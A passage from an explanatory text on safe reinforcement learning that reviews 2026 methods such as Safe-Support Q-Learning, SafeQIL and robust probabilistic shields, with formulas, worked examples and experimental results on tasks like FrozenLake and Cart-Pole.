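Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, require that the learner visit no unsafe states during training. Their algorithm starts with a behaviour policy that the designer believes is safe. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the learner to discover a better one. The designer can write it by hand, add randomness to a conventional controller, or train a network to imitate safe recordings. The behaviour policy never changes during training, and Q-learning can learn from the data it collects because Q-learning is off-policy.

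The difficulty is the maximum in the update. The data contains no falls, so nothing lowers the value of an action that would cause one, and that value can stay too high, as with the blocked actions under a shield. Lim and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a weighted average of exponentials:

target = r + γ · T · ln( Σ_b w(b | s′) · exp( Q(s′, b) / T ) )

The weight w(b | s′) is roughly the probability that the behaviour policy would choose action b in s′. As the temperature T approaches zero, the expression approaches the highest value among actions with a positive weight, and as T grows, it approaches the average value under the behaviour policy.

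The formula is the solution to a trade-off. For each next state, suppose the learner could pick any probabilities π for its actions, but had to pay for departing from the behaviour policy. It would choose them to maximise

Σ_b π(b) · Q(s′, b) − T · KL(π, w)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_b π(b) · ln( π(b) / w(b) ), a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The highest achievable total is the logarithm in the target. The probabilities that achieve it are

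π(b) = w(b) · exp( Q(s′, b) / T ) / Σ_a w(a) · exp( Q(s′, a) / T )

The learner uses the second formula to extract a policy after it has learned the Q-values. Lim and colleagues proved that exactly one set of Q-values satisfies the new update rule. With continuous actions, the learner estimates the sum from a sample of actions and trains a second network to approximate the policy.

Suppose s′ offers a safe action worth 5 with weight 0.99 and an action missing from the data, with weight 0.01. The immediate reward and γ are left out:

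| Rating of the unseen action | Its weight | T | Value of s′ | Chance that the extracted policy takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 1 | 5.17 | 17% |
| 12 | 0.01 | 1 | 7.48 | 92% |
| 12 | 0.01 | 10 | 5.10 | 2% |
| Any | 0 | Any | 5 | 0% |

In the first row, the new target nearly removes the error, since the ordinary maximum would be 8. But the exponential grows quickly, and at a rating of 12 the low weight no longer offsets it. The last column matters more for safety, because the finished policy would take the unseen action on 17% of visits in the first case and 92% in the second. A higher temperature prevents this, but the resulting policy improves less on the behaviour policy. Only a weight of zero excludes the action completely.

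Lim and colleagues mix a small uniform probability into the behaviour policy so that no weight is exactly zero, because the divergence is otherwise infinite for some choices of π. With two actions, mixing in 2% gives the weights in the example. The mixing affects the extracted policy but not safety during training, since the original behaviour policy collects the data. A designer who knows which actions the behaviour policy excludes could leave them out of both sums, which amounts to masking them.

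Lim and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the behaviour policy makes no unsafe visits. They call this assumption "primarily conceptual" and accept a small probability of unsafe visits in practice. A network trained on safe recordings may also choose an action that appears in none of them, so they use such a policy only to compute weights while learning from the recordings, not to collect new data.

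### What the experiments found

The first test was FrozenLake, a grid of 16 cells with holes in the ice, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and falling into a hole gives nothing. A hand-written behaviour policy that never moved into a hole collected the data. Ordinary Q-learning and the new method both learned from this data, and over five runs both ended with better policies than the hand-written one. The new method learned faster and varied less between runs.

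This task suits ordinary Q-learning because the unseen moves into holes kept their starting value of 0 in both tables. That is the lowest possible value in this task, so those moves never ranked above the others. On the cliff grid, the same starting value made untried steps over the edge rank highest.

The second test was Cart-Pole, with episodes of up to 500 steps. Lim and colleagues counted a pole angle above 9 degrees as unsafe, and the episode ended at 12 degrees. The behaviour policy imitated a conventional feedback controller. They tried six settings, which differed in the type of action and the source of the behaviour policy, and compared the method with up to six others.

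With two discrete actions, the method reached the best possible score, while most of the other methods failed or were unstable. It also learned steadily with continuous actions and a hand-designed behaviour policy. In these four settings, its Q-values agreed closely with the returns its policy achieved. But with continuous actions and a behaviour policy learned from recordings, it scored poorly and its Q-values were inaccurate. Some of the other methods did better there because they extrapolated beyond the data, which this method is designed to prevent.

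Lim and colleagues compared the safety of policies with similar scores. Among policies scoring near the full 500, those trained with their method had the smallest maximum pole angle in every setting and the lowest rate of unsafe episodes in almost all. Some of these policies still had unsafe episodes, so safe training data did not guarantee a safe policy. Both tasks are very small, and designers already know how to solve them, so a safe behaviour policy is unusually easy to supply.

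### Familiar actions and safe actions

The mathematics closely resembles offline Q-learning, in which a learner has only a fixed set of records. The central problem there is that the maximum over Q-values selects actions whose values are overestimated, and the learner can't test them. Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a model of the behaviour in the records and considers only actions that this model generates. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) allows any action but lowers the Q-values of actions that the records don't support.

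Both methods keep the learner close to familiar actions, but familiar actions aren't necessarily safe. Suppose the records contain 10,000 trips by the delivery robot's short route, with its 10% risk of disaster. If the penalty is only 30, that route has a higher average return than the safe one, and with so much data, nothing in either method would lead the robot to avoid it. Lim and colleagues also distinguish familiar actions from safe ones. Their method differs from standard offline learning mainly in its assumption that the data-collecting policy was safe.

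A designer can add that assumption to BCQ or CQL by deleting every unsafe episode from the records, but this also deletes evidence of which actions are dangerous. If the robot swerved a thousand times and fell 900 times, deleting the falls leaves 100 records in which swerving did no harm. Removing every use of the dangerous action works better, but the designer must know which action was responsible.

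### Demonstrations without cost labels

Sometimes people can show a robot how to behave safely but can't state the rule they are following. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) proposes SafeQIL for this case. SafeQIL builds on SAC and receives rewards but no information about costs. A separate network, the discriminator, estimates the probability p that a state comes from the demonstrations.

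The learner's reward is the sum of the ordinary reward, weighted by p, and a safety penalty of ln p, weighted by 1 − p. At p = 0.9 the weighted penalty is about −0.01, and at p = 0.01 it is about −4.6. To limit optimism about unfamiliar states, SafeQIL also compares each one with the most similar demonstrated state and pushes the unfamiliar state's Q-value down if it exceeds the demonstrated state's value. However, the published formula selects the state with the lowest similarity score, so anyone repeating the work should check the code.

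Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations per task, steering simulated robots by keyboard without incurring any cost. They trained each method three times and tested it on 40 episodes:

| Task | Cost of plain SAC | Cost of SafeQIL | Reward of SafeQIL | Reward of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to a goal past hazards | 49 | 34 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside boundaries | 392 | 29 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
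| Press the right button | 299 | 70 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push a box to a goal | 245 | 57 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 92% without using any cost labels. But every resulting cost exceeds the benchmark's usual limit of 25, and on three of the four tasks the human earned more reward with no violations. The study provides limited evidence that each part of the method helps. On the first task, removing the cap on unfamiliar states lowered the average cost from 34 to 29, although the results then varied much more between runs.

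SafeQIL also goes beyond the demonstrated behaviour while it learns. It collects new experience with its own policy and no shield, and its discriminator needs those undemonstrated states for comparison. The demonstrations therefore make the finished policy less dangerous than one trained with plain SAC, but they don't protect the robot during training.

### A shield built from records

Records can also supply the model that a shield needs. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. They count the transitions in a fixed dataset and put an interval around each estimated probability. The half-width of the interval is

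√( ln(2 / δ) / (2 · N) )

where N is the number of times the action appears in that state and δ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true value. Dividing a total error of 10% among 1,000 transitions gives δ = 0.0001. If 2% of trips by a shortcut ended in a fall, the upper bound is about 24% after 100 trips and 9% after 1,000. Like the robust version of the adaptive shield, this one assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals, so a risk threshold of 20% would block the shortcut only in the first case.

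The second part of the method improves on the policy that collected the data. The new policy keeps the old probability of any action that is rare in the records. Among the other actions, it shifts probability to the one that looks best. This existing technique, SPIBB, assumes that the old policy is safe, so Galesloot and colleagues first remove the actions that the shield blocks and divide their probability equally among the rest.

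With 90% confidence, every action the shield allows then leaves the agent able to continue within the risk threshold. The guarantee holds only if every state has such an action. It also doesn't count risk already taken, so the total over an episode can exceed the threshold, as with the other shields of this kind.

Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four simulated tasks. With little data, shielded methods generally earned more reward than unshielded ones, and the difference was largest in the worst 1% of runs. In a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, the worst shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In an 8-by-8 frozen lake task, policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

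The study infers safety from rewards instead of counting violations. A policy with a negative average return must sometimes enter an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive one may do so too. The datasets came from policies that acted at random between 50% and 95% of the time, so they could contain many of the accidents that a real operator would want to avoid. A cautious operator's records would leave wide intervals around every unusual action.

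In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use similar intervals but track a risk budget, as ProSh does, so the limit covers the whole episode. With enough data, their shield comes close to permitting the best safe policy. They sample every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times, which requires a simulator. The designer must know either which transitions are possible or a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition, because no number of samples can prove that an unseen transition never happens.

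The experiments compared these shields, which use intervals, with shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. The shields without intervals earned high rewards but often missed the required safety level when samples were small or moderate. The shields with intervals met it, but for one Pacman task they couldn't be built until there was enough data. Each safety estimate came from only 15 test episodes per run, too few to confirm a small violation rate. The comparison still gives a practical reason to account for uncertainty in the estimated probabilities.

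### Before the first real run

A policy learned entirely from safe records is not tested in the world until its first real run. Before that run, the designer can give the policy recorded states and check how probable its choices are under the original behaviour policy, without any smoothing. If a choice has a probability near zero, nobody has observed its outcome.

The policy must agree well with the records, but that isn't enough, because one unfamiliar choice can lead to states that the records don't cover. The first runs should therefore be slow and short, with the original controller ready to take over if the policy enters unfamiliar states.

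The designer can check a safety critic the same way as Q-values, by grouping the executed actions by predicted risk and comparing the predictions with what happened in each group. The filter should be on during this test, and the critic should be trained to predict risk under the filtered policy, because the risk under the unfiltered policy is different. The test can't show whether the blocked actions were dangerous, since they were never executed. Checking that requires a simulator or letting the robot try them.
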